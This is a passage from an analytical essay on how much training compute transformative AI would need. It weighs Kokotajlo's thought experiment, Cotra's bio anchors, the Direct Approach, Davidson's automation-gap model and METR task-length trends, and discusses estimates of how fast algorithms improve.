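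The precedent for Skunkworks, which doesn't aim to produce a mind, is a spacecraft antenna that NASA engineers designed with an evolutionary search program. A pair of the evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of the contractor's antennas. Kokotajlo admitted he wasn't sure a far more powerful version of the search program would be a big deal.

Someone may give a high answer to the fairy question because they believe a computer could find the missing idea by trial and error. A high answer therefore doesn't imply that researchers only need to make current models bigger.

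### The answers people gave

Kokotajlo put the probability that it would be enough at 90 per cent. Going by his own reasoning alone, he would have said 99, because he couldn't describe a plausible world in which all five projects failed. He subtracted nine points to allow for other people's disagreement and for obstacles he hadn't thought of.

He measured the chart of Cotra's distribution with a ruler and read her answer as 50 per cent. He thought this reading was accurate to within about five points, and her weights for the anchors supported it.

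Readers who answered a poll attached to the post mostly agreed with Kokotajlo, which surprised him. After talking to people who disagreed, he lowered his answer to 80 per cent. He took off about five points in case the scaling laws break down and the other projects also fail, another ten in case long training examples are unavoidable whatever the learning method, and the last five for unknown obstacles.

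The deduction for scaling laws looks too small. He multiplied a 15 per cent chance that OmegaStar and Crystal Nights fail by a 30 per cent chance that the remaining projects then fail too. But if intelligence depends on something nobody has understood, all five could fail for that same reason. The ten points deducted for long examples now look generous by comparison, at least for tasks that take hours, since models have learned many such tasks after training mostly on short examples.

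Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the brain's speed for Cotra's report, gave a 65 per cent probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough and a 25 per cent probability that 10^29 would be. He was forecasting AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and understand their strategic situation, which is a somewhat different target from TAI. Of his 65 percentage points, 35 were for systems trained over short horizons, and the other 30 depended on kinds of training that need more compute or on search.

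### Large inputs and unknown results

Kokotajlo described the inputs to each project in detail but said little about the results. nostalgebraist objected that all of Skunkworks could be replaced by a remark that more compute would presumably help with engineering simulations. Amp(GPT-7) had the same problem. Its numbers were huge, but nobody knows how the number of generations relates to the resulting abilities. A smaller version was already possible in 2020. By Kokotajlo's accounting, the compute that trained GPT-3 could have run 1,600 organisations for 1,600 generations, with 100,000 calls each. It is unclear why 50,000 generations would be enough if 1,600 are too few to produce anything remarkable.

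Kokotajlo accepted that he could have argued for the results at greater length, but the post was already long and he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. He had chosen a trillionfold increase over a millionfold one partly to keep his sketches far from anything a company could build soon. When another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how OmegaStar would transform anything, Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills that a transformative system needs, such as reasoning, persuasion and awareness of its own situation. The forecaster would then ask whether the training rewards those skills, whether the network is big enough to learn them, and whether it trains for long enough. This procedure is better than judging by the size of 10^35, but he didn't carry it out for any of the projects.

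He based his argument on two trends that he expected to continue. Larger language models had predicted text better, and they had also acquired abilities that smaller ones lacked. Carlsmith cited an exception from DeepMind's work on a language model called Gopher, where extra size helped much less with mathematics, logic and common sense than with other subjects. Models have since become very good at mathematics, but developers used both more compute and new training methods to get there, so we can't tell from the improvement what the fairy's researchers would have achieved with compute alone.

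Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tested Neuromorph by considering whether it would work for the best-studied nematode, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which cost roughly $3. Shah argued that if the method would probably work for human brains, someone should already have used it to produce a convincing worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to imitate per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each of its 302 neurons individually, while a human genome can't do that for billions. Shah answered that even a worm a hundred times harder would cost only $300. Researchers had used a similar search on simulated worms in 2005 and got some wormlike movement, but neither man knew that literature well enough to judge whether the result counted.

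Shah's general reason for doubt also applies to the other projects. An ambitious plan leaves many details unspecified, a few of them turn out to be extremely hard, and people usually find out which ones only by trying. Kokotajlo had already ranked Neuromorph as the least likely of the five to work, and the exchange made him less confident in it.

### Where the extra probability goes

Nobody expected companies to have 10^35 FLOP soon. Kokotajlo argues that a forecaster who becomes more confident that 10^35 FLOP would be enough should also become more confident that smaller amounts would be, and should therefore expect earlier dates. If the probability that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough rises from 50 to 80 per cent, 30 percentage points move from requirements above 10^35 to lower ones, and the forecast depends on how those points are spread across the lower requirements.

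The table below is based on a rough reading of Cotra's anchors, with 10 percentage points of probability below 10^29 FLOP, 15 between 10^29 and 10^32, and 25 between 10^32 and 10^35. Within each range, the probability is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude. The last column uses the pace implied by her 2020 forecast, in which effective compute grows by about 2.4 orders of magnitude over the 2040s.

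| Where the 30 points go | R ≤ 10^29 | R ≤ 10^32 | R ≤ 10^35 | Median R (FLOP) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 25% | 50% | 10^35 | Just after 2050 |
| All lower amounts, in proportion | 16% | 40% | 80% | 6 × 10^32 | 9 years earlier |
| Only 10^32 to 10^35 | 10% | 25% | 80% | 2 × 10^33 | 7 years earlier |
| Only 10^34 to 10^35 | 10% | 25% | 80% | 2 × 10^34 | 3 years earlier |

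The proportional case reproduces Kokotajlo's calculation. Every probability below 10^35 grows by a factor of 80/50, or 1.6. Cotra's forecast gave a 30 per cent chance of transformative AI by a little after 2040, and that chance rises to 48 per cent, so Kokotajlo claimed that the median should move about ten years earlier. He considered this estimate cautious because it leaves an abrupt drop in probability at 10^35 that nobody would believe in.

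If the points go only to amounts between 10^32 and 10^35 FLOP, the chance that 10^29 or 10^32 FLOP is enough doesn't change. The median still moves by about seven years, because Cotra's median was at the top of that range. So his ten-year claim depends less on how the points are spread than the argument about it might suggest, though the chance of TAI in the near future depends on it entirely.

The shift also changes the date less if effective compute grows quickly. If algorithms improve threefold annually, effective compute has recently grown by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, lowering the median requirement from 10^35 to 6 × 10^32 FLOP brings the date forward by less than two years.

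Reviewers of the post doubted that any of the probability should go to the lowest amounts of compute. One argued that learning somebody could make a product with a trillion dollars is no reason to think they could make it with a million. Kokotajlo replied with an analogy about a bridge. Suppose you have no idea whether a local bridge will take a hundred tons of steel or a billion, and then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000. You would rule out the largest figures, but you would have no reason to move all their probability to just below 450,000. In a comment reproduced in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, he wrote that after such an update "you will move a bunch of it to the 0-6 OOM range".

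But proportional updating can go wrong, as another reviewer showed with two coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Now you learn that the second coin landed heads, so you can't have scored 3. Scaling up the remaining chances in proportion would give 67 per cent for a score of 1 and 33 per cent for a score of 2. The right answer is 50 per cent each, because the two coins are independent. Similarly, somebody may think that 10^29 FLOP would be enough only if researchers stumble on a surprisingly effective combination of methods. Hearing about Crystal Nights shouldn't make them think that any more likely. This reviewer ended up expecting some increase in probability at the low end, but a smaller one than proportional updating gives.

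Kokotajlo conceded that proportional updating isn't automatic, and argued instead from the shape of the curve. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance that 10^35 would be enough, but only 20 per cent that 10^29 would be, puts 60 points on the six orders of magnitude in between. They must then think a requirement of 10^34 far more likely than one of 10^36, although nobody knows enough to distinguish the two. He thought that anyone at 80 per cent for 10^35 should have at least 50 per cent by 10^32 and about 25 per cent by 10^29. That is more than proportional updating gives in the table, where only 6 of the 30 points end up below 10^29. A reviewer answered that a steep drop above 10^35 might be reasonable, since if all these projects failed with a trillion times more compute, the difficulty would have to be so fundamental that another factor of ten would hardly help.

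How far a forecaster should spread the extra probability below 10^35 FLOP depends on which projects they believe in. With a million times less compute than the fairy provides, Crystal Nights would have to be a trillion times more efficient than evolution, and Neuromorph would have enough for only 10,000 brain-years. Someone who trusts mainly these two should put most of the extra probability near 10^35. Language models lose less when compute is cut. With 10^29 FLOP, researchers could train one with 10^14 parameters on 10^14 tokens, and Kokotajlo estimated that about this much compute would take a model past human level at predicting text. A forecaster convinced by Amp(GPT-7) therefore has much better grounds for spreading the extra probability widely.

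Developers have since covered much of the range the reviewers disagreed about. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest known run of mid-2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If that run is counted as having fallen short, the chance that another three orders of magnitude would be enough is 24 out of the remaining 84 points, or 29 per cent, in the proportional case, and 15 out of 90, or 17 per cent, if the extra points had all gone above 10^32. The disagreement still matters because effective compute could grow by those three orders of magnitude in two and a half years at the recent pace.

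### An experiment nobody can run

About three trillion H100s running at full speed would need a year to perform 10^35 FLOP. With better algorithms, a smaller run may one day have the same effect, but that wouldn't answer the question, because those algorithms may include the new ideas that the fairy withholds.

The question can still show two people why they disagree. If both answer 80 per cent but one expects TAI twenty years later than the other, they probably disagree about how fast compute will grow and algorithms will improve, so they don't need to argue about brains. Kokotajlo recommends changing the amount to suit the group, using 10^29 FLOP if everyone thinks 10^35 is ample and 10^41 if everyone thinks it is too little. The approach worked in his own case. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Ege Erdil, he began explaining how he and Cotra differed by saying that he centred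 the compute requirement a few orders of magnitude lower than she did.

It is much less useful for finding out who is right. A vivid description of OmegaStar can raise a reader's answer without giving them any new information, and a reader who can't think of an obstacle may not know enough about the engineering. The agreement in the poll is also weak evidence, because everyone who voted had just read the same five sketches.

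Smaller experiments are informative mostly when they succeed. A project that works with 10^30 FLOP would also have worked with 10^35, but a failure at 10^30 doesn't show whether 10^35 would be enough. Amp(GPT-7) has come closest to such a trial. Developers now routinely set up language models to use tools, write their own code and keep notes for later steps, and the largest known training run used about 200 million times less compute than the fairy offers. This is a reason to give smaller amounts of compute a good share of the probability, although these systems also depend on training methods that nobody had in 2020, and nobody has bred them for 50,000 generations.

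## Estimating the requirement from scaling laws and from work already automated

Forecasters can use the performance of language models to estimate R in two ways, neither of which starts from a brain. One is to extrapolate the models' prediction error to the level at which their writing would pass for an expert's. The other is to estimate how much paid work the models can already do and how much more compute they would need to do the rest. Both methods start from something observable today, but each also requires a second number that is much harder to estimate.

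### How much text a judge would need

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed the method now known as the Direct Approach. It assumes that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 chess moves, on average, to tell reliably that the player is a program and not another grandmaster. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so within any one game the program must play at about grandmaster level. With a language model, the judge reads tokens instead of moves.

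The calculation starts from the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average prediction error per token, N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the floor that remains after unlimited training. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives the result for a developer who divides the compute, C, as well as possible between a bigger model and more text:

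L − E = 1070 / C^0.154.

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its remaining error is 0.14 nats per token. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.4 bits.

The remaining error, L − E, also measures how easily a judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. A judge who knows exactly how likely each is to write any given word next can update the odds after every word. If a person would write "cat" next 3 per cent of the time and the model only 1 per cent, seeing "cat" triples the odds that the writer is a person. The next word may push the odds back, but over a long text the logarithm of the odds moves towards the truth by about L − E per token. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so a judge who starts at even odds and stops at 10 to 1 needs about 2.3 / (L − E) tokens, which is 17 tokens for GPT-4.

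Real judges don't know these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people take in the same evidence more slowly by a constant factor, s, which they call the slowdown. The amount of text a model can write before a judge catches it is then

T = s × 2.3 / (L − E).

If s is 10, GPT-4 lasts for 170 tokens, or about 150 words.

The forecaster now has to choose a T long enough to represent the job. Barnett thinks the main difficulty in automating intellectual work is getting a machine to reason reliably over long sequences, so he treats length as a measure of difficulty. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the scientific paper as its standard, because a machine that could do publishable science cheaply would probably be transformative. It puts the average paper at 5,600 tokens. With s at 10, a model that lasts 5,600 tokens needs a remaining error of 0.0041 nats per token,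 about 3 per cent of GPT-4's. By the scaling law, training it would take 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

For Liu's own example, a 4,000-word paper, the requirement is about two billion times GPT-4's training compute, or 4 × 10^34 FLOP. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, that much compute would cost 200 years of world output. Liu concludes that the first AGI won't be a scaled-up GPT trained on lightly filtered text. The cost estimate assumes that neither chips nor algorithms improve after 2023, but the conclusion about the training method still looks sound, since developers have already added a great deal to that method.

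### How fast people catch a machine

The scaling law raises compute to such a small power that the estimate is extremely sensitive to T and s. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the required compute by about 90, as does making the judge twice as fast. In 2023 Epoch AI had no measurements of either quantity for this purpose, so it polled its staff. Their median for s was 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290, and their 80 per cent interval for T ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The table applies the formula above to these values.

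| Text the model must sustain | s = 10 | s = 53 | s = 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 4 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^22 |
| 5,600 tokens | 1.5 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 222,000 tokens | 3 × 10^45 | 7 × 10^40 | 10^36 |

The highest and lowest entries are almost 23 orders of magnitude apart. Both combine unlikely values, but the range is still at least as wide as the one Barnett and Besiroglu criticised in Cotra's work. Because the lowest entry is less compute than GPT-3's training used, Barnett and Besiroglu, like Cotra, had to remove probability from amounts of compute that developers had already tried.

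They argue more convincingly that experiments could narrow the range. They suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it, and comparing their judgments with those of an ideal judge. They would also test the whole method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute it took to match people.

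Liu made a rough estimate of s from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time, after exchanges that Liu estimated at 30 to 50 tokens. This works out to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token, compared with the 0.14 available to an ideal judge of GPT-4, so s is between 5 and 14. On this estimate, a model would need between about 2 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP to sustain a paper of average length, several orders of magnitude more than with Epoch AI's median for s.

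This is one crude measurement. The game used several bots, and the companies behind them hadn't published their training compute. The players could ask questions, which helps a judge, but they had no training in spotting machines. Also, s may not stay constant over longer texts. Someone reading a whole paper can notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the data, a flaw that no 50-token sample would reveal.

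### Why the result is an upper bound

Passing for an expert is enough to show that a model is competent, but it isn't necessary. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player while making moves that no person would make. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) explains the assumption with software: if nobody can tell whether an expert or an AI produced a code repository, the AI can program, but it might also be able to program without passing this test. To pass, it has to reproduce people's spelling mistakes and favourite phrases, which have nothing to do with ability, as well as their reasoning.

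Recent models suggest that the bound is very loose. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2022, the formula predicts that the model from the largest known run of mid-2025 could write about 460 tokens before a judge with a slowdown of 10 identified it as a machine, or 2,500 tokens with a slowdown of 53. Yet models that year were completing software tasks that take experts hours, without being able to pass for human over anything close to the amount of text those tasks involve.

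Epoch AI moved its whole distribution down to allow for the bound being too high. It multiplied the distance between each estimate and 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so a bound of 10^32 FLOP became a requirement of 10^30. It chose that fraction because it judged that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if developers keep using models of the present kind.

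The estimate could also be too low, in which case it isn't an upper bound. The simplest reason would be that the scaling law stops holding somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. DeepMind also fitted the law to general internet text, while the target is scientific writing. Barnett suggests adding about two orders of magnitude to correct for this difference.

A less obvious problem is that the floor, E, may include more than the randomness in human writing, which is all the method takes it to be. Researchers estimate E by fitting a curve to the errors of actual networks, so it may also include things that people know and this kind of network can never learn. Suppose those things account for 0.01 nats per token. That is less than 1 per cent of DeepMind's figure for E, 1.69 nats per token, and far too little for the fit to detect. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would still catch the model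 after about 2,300 tokens, however much compute the developer used. The Direct Approach can't show that scaling is enough, because it assumes that networks can learn everything in human text that isn't random.

The formula also uses averages, even though a single wrong token can ruin a proof. Training measures a model's error on text written by people, but the judge reads text written by the model. Liu treats the two errors as roughly equal once the model is close to human. However, a model that occasionally writes something no person would write could have a low error on human text and still be identified by the judge from one sentence.

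### Barnett's own distribution

Barnett first set out the approach in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, where he gave a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP and a reasonable hard upper bound of 10^40 FLOP, using 2022 algorithms. His May 2023 essay for Epoch AI, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, gives a full distribution with a median of about 10^32 FLOP, using 2023 algorithms. The standard deviation is about three orders of magnitude, so roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP.

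If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2023, Barnett's median is equivalent to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a tenth of Cotra's medium-horizon median. At the same rate of improvement, the largest known run of mid-2025 was equivalent to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Barnett's distribution gives only about a 7 per cent chance that the requirement is below that, so the run's failure to produce transformative AI should barely change his estimate.

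Barnett also gave a 47 per cent chance of TAI before 2043, which depends on much more than R. He dated TAI to the first year when world output or energy use is 30 per cent above its previous peak, or when fewer than a billion people remain alive. He expected this within 15 years if nothing serious delayed it. Allowing for regulation, war and errors in his model moved his median to 2045. Slow progress in general-purpose robots had also made him doubt the earliest dates, since much of the world's work is physical. A reader who thinks he overestimated those delays can reject the 47 per cent and still accept his estimate of 10^32.

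### Working back from the tasks AI can do

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, takes an economic approach. It is about how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. Davidson's median requirement for AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks, is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The figure itself comes from biology. It is in line with Cotra's report but about an order of magnitude higher, because full automation is a higher standard than TAI.

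Davidson added a gap between the effective compute needed to automate some tasks and that needed for AGI. He estimated that AI able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need 10,000 times less effective compute than AGI. The version of the model that others later used has a further factor of 100 between 1 per cent and 20 per cent. He based the gap on several considerations, including how much extra size helps models in different fields and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. The variety of tasks in an economy suggests a wide gap, since AI suits some of them much better than others. Someone who thinks AGI is close should expect a narrow gap, because AI still does so little of the world's work.

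With a gap, a forecaster can estimate R from present models. If a model trained with effective compute C₀ can automate some known share of tasks, then

R = C₀ × 10^g,

where g is the number of orders of magnitude between that share and 100 per cent.

In 2025 a forecaster named Crox used this to revise Davidson's figure. Crox judged that the models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate between 1 and 10 per cent of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5 per cent. Crox put their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, partly by guessing the models' sizes from their prices. Going from 2.5 to 100 per cent takes about 5.4 more orders of magnitude of effective compute on Davidson's scale, so R is about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This is almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10^36, and it moves the date of full automation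 in Davidson's model about eight years earlier, before any change to the growth rates.

The table shows how the answer depends on the two inputs. It uses Davidson's proportions, with a third of the gap below 20 per cent and two-thirds above.

| Total gap from 1% to 100% | 1% automated now | 2.5% now | 10% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 10^31 FLOP | 4 × 10^30 | 10^30 |
| 6 (Davidson's central estimate) | 10^33 | 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 |
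| 8 | 10^35 | 10^34 | 9 × 10^32 |

Whether AI can do 1 per cent of AI research or 10 per cent is debatable, but at Davidson's gap the answer changes R by only one and a half orders of magnitude. Changing the gap from four orders of magnitude to eight changes R by three or four.

### Is the gap right?

By Davidson's original figures, AI able to do 1 per cent of tasks would have needed about 10^30 FLOP. Crox thought that models trained with a thousandth of that compute were already past 1 per cent, so at least one of the original figures must be wrong. Crox kept the gap and lowered R. Someone who trusts the original R of 10^36 FLOP could instead keep it and conclude that going from 2.5 to 100 per cent takes nine orders of magnitude more compute, which fits the observation equally well.

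The wider gap is plausible. The first tasks that AI takes over are the ones that suit it best, such as writing short programs, and the last may be as hard as learning an unfamiliar job with little instruction. Crox partly allowed for this in a cautious scenario, with 1 per cent of work automated and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which gives 10^35 FLOP. However, TAI requires less compute than full automation if AI can transform the economy while people still do some of the work.

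Measuring the automated share again with a later model would help test Davidson's estimate of the gap. On his scale, moving from 2.5 to 20 per cent should take about 25 times more effective compute. If it took a thousand times more, the gap would be wider than he thought, at least for the easier tasks. But developers now reveal so little about training that outsiders would have to guess the compute. Four of the six orders of magnitude also lie above 20 per cent, where measurements of easier tasks are a poor guide.

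### What counts as automated

In Davidson's model, AI can automate a task if organisations would profit from handing it over and could make the necessary changes within a year by prioritising them. This includes tasks that organisations haven't yet handed over, so employment and sales figures don't directly measure the share of tasks AI can automate.

Crox relied mostly on tests of AI models. METR had found that 2024 models could handle research and software tasks that take a skilled person about half an hour. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering problems, the best models matched human researchers when both had about four hours. Problems like these come with clear instructions and a score, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try. AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed disagreed about when AI would take over much of their work, but expected it to start with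 software engineering rather than choosing hypotheses.

Crox also checked the estimate against researchers' pay. One per cent of the work of a researcher who costs $500,000 a year is worth about $400 a month, and Crox thought that companies would pay at least that for AI tools. Their willingness to pay would show that the tools are useful, but not that they automate tasks. A search engine is probably worth $400 a month to a researcher too, though it hasn't automated 1 per cent of research.

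The calculation also mixes two kinds of work, because Crox's estimate covers AI research while Davidson's gap covers cognitive tasks across the economy. Davidson expects AI research to be automated first, and in his model automating 20 per cent of it corresponds to automating about 6 per cent of the wider economy. If the same ratio holds at lower levels, 2.5 per cent of AI research corresponds to 0.75 per cent of the economy, and R rises to about 1.5 × 10^33 FLOP. If automating AI research would be enough, as Cotra came to think, the wider economy matters less and the lower figure for R may be closer.

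Crox's 2 × 10^32 FLOP becomes about 2 × 10^33 FLOP when converted to 2020 algorithms, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year. This is very close to Barnett's converted median, but the match is weak confirmation because the estimates aren't fully independent. Davidson's gap draws partly on animal brains, and Barnett chose his median by judgement, knowing Cotra's results. The figures make a brain-sized requirement plausible, but each could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

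### The requirement as an input

Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), also links the share of tasks that AI can do to effective compute. It adds investors who decide how much to spend on chips based on the profits they expect from automation. The compute needed for full automation is an input, so the model's results show what would follow from a particular value of R but are not evidence for that value. *GATE* also notes that few studies compare the past performance of economic models of AI, and expects this to continue.

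Davidson's framework has the same limitation. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, it assumes that better software only reduces the compute needed for AGI, and that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm. Observing that AI has automated 2.5 per cent of some kind of work can't test whether a new paradigm is needed. A forecaster who thinks the last tasks need a new idea would say that g has no finite value.

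### Replacing FLOP with task length

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released a model that estimates how long METR's time horizon has to be before AI can fully automate programming. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The model has no compute requirement for transformative AI, but it does include effective compute, which drives the growth of the time horizon. The group updated the model in 2026.

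The practical reason for the change is that forecasters can check task length with every major release. Nobody will know whether 10^33 FLOP was the right requirement until a developer has used the equivalent amount, and even then the answer will depend on a disputed conversion between old and new algorithms. METR's measurements reflect better training methods without this conversion. Unlike prediction error, they also concern useful work.

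The forecaster still has to choose a threshold, which plays much the same role as R. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching a month of full-time work from there would take about three and a half doublings, a year seven, and a century between thirteen and fourteen. A forecaster could defend any of these as the point at which AI replaces programmers. A month-long task may already include every skill the job needs. But the threshold may need to be longer, because a large software project can take a team a hundred person-years and METR's standard allows the model to fail half the time.

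The doublings may not be equally hard, either. A person who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one, so the AI Futures model allows each doubling to take less effective compute than the one before. How quickly the doublings get easier is mostly a matter of judgement, since METR's tests aren't reliable for such long tasks. A trend in software problems is also weaker evidence about work whose results take months to judge.

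The task-length approach also has no equivalent of the evolution anchor, because there is no precedent to suggest that the time horizon will keep rising until it reaches the threshold. It might level off at a few weeks if longer tasks require a way of learning that current models lack, and the measurements so far would look the same whether or not it does.

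## Turning the requirement into a date, and how past forecasts fared

A forecaster who has settled on a compute requirement needs one more number to get a date: the rate at which effective compute grows. If it grows by the same factor g every year, then

years to wait = log(R / present effective compute) / log(g).

With base-10 logarithms, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude that remain, and the denominator is the number that developers cover in a year. The largest training runs of 2020 used around 10^23 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^35, near the middle of Cotra's distribution, was twelve orders of magnitude away. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year, but actual growth was 10.7-fold. The first rate covers 0.56 of an order of magnitude a year, which makes the wait about 22 years. The second covers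 1.03, which makes it about 12.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* divides the growth into three trends: developers spend more on training, computation gets cheaper, and algorithms get more efficient. Incremental ideas affect the forecast only through algorithmic efficiency. Because the three growth factors multiply, a method that halves the compute needed for some result brings the date forward by as much as halving chip prices or doubling the budget.

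### Why Cotra's median came later

If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach 10^35 FLOP in about 2042, but Cotra's median forecast was just after 2050. The 2042 date assumes constant growth, whereas she expected growth to slow.

She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two to two and a half years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, also down to a limit. According to a comment under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, and every three years or more for the rest. The total reduction was capped at between a hundredfold and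 a hundred-thousandfold, depending on the anchor.

For the medium-horizon anchor, these rates together increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so each order of magnitude takes two and a half years. Algorithms would reach their thousandfold limit after about 20 years. Spending would reach its limit in the 2040s and then grow only as fast as the economy, at 3 per cent a year. Effective compute would then grow less than 1.4-fold a year, mostly from cheaper chips, and each further order of magnitude would take about seven and a half years. Cotra let the trends level off gradually, so her slowdown is less abrupt, but the slowdown still explains how the last order of magnitude or two could add most of a decade.

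Her median date is also later because she gave a 10 per cent probability to R lying beyond every anchor, and assumed no TAI this century in that case. The probability of TAI in the remaining cases must therefore reach about 56 per cent for the overall probability to reach 50 per cent.

Davidson's model had a similar limit. It capped training at 10 per cent of the world's computing hardware, so with its original settings physical compute grew by only about 25 per cent a year after 2029.

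### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012, and recorded the compute used. The compute required halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. They also cited software for certain optimisation problems, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades.

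Cotra then slowed these rates to allow for the difference between a fixed test and a transformative task. She said she had done very little research on this part of the model, less than on any other. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap between her assumption and the threefold gain that Epoch AI later used. Most of the rest comes from relying on image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown had also reported faster gains for some language models and game-playing systems.

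Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of measurement for language models and found that the compute needed for a given prediction error fell about threefold a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the yearly fall was about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has put the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year for developers who are catching up.

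Catching up to a level that a leading model has already reached is easier than getting there first. A developer can copy methods that others have shown to work, or train on the stronger model's output, which researchers call distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it was distilled from, with about 3 per cent of the training compute. The first transformative model will have no stronger model to learn from, so a catch-up rate is too high to use for E(t).

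Published estimates of yearly progress in training methods, as collected by Epoch AI, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold once error bars are included. Nobody runs the obvious experiment of training a frontier-sized model with each successive year's methods. Researchers instead collect existing models and record each one's training compute, test scores and release date. Some then pick a score and track how the least compute needed to reach it has fallen over time. This occasionally gives absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year, because each trend is based on only a handful of models. Others fit an equation that relates compute, ability and time, but they usually have to assume that every company has equally good methods at any given moment. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one such paper estimated.

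Hardly any of this work captures improvements in post-training, because companies publish little about it. The newsletter's author still gives a best guess of tenfold improvement a year across all of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times, but says this guess might change from day to day.

Comparisons at a fixed amount of compute are more informative because they don't require converting between large and small training runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this and similar models, Epoch AI estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and estimates a gain between 1-fold and 10-fold, with a best guess of about fourfold, based on very few data points.

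The ideas behind such gains are hard to identify. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks look fairly similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates the improvements one at a time. It attributes a two- or threefold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token. Five other well-known refinements together give less than 1.5-fold, and the post includes another twofold for tricks not on its list. Multiplied together, these estimates give a total gain of about ninefold.

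Epoch AI thinks better data probably accounts for most of the gain. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily, add text that other models have written, and pay specialist firms for examples of the tasks they care about. One of these firms, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025.

If that is right, Cotra's reason for caution applies again. Data aimed at coding makes a model better at coding for a given amount of compute, but it may do little for a task that nobody has collected data on. So a threefold or sixfold gain on today's tests could come with a much smaller reduction in R. The gap should be narrower for a forecaster who counts automating AI research as transformative, because developers now collect data for tasks close to that.

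### Gains that appear only at large scale

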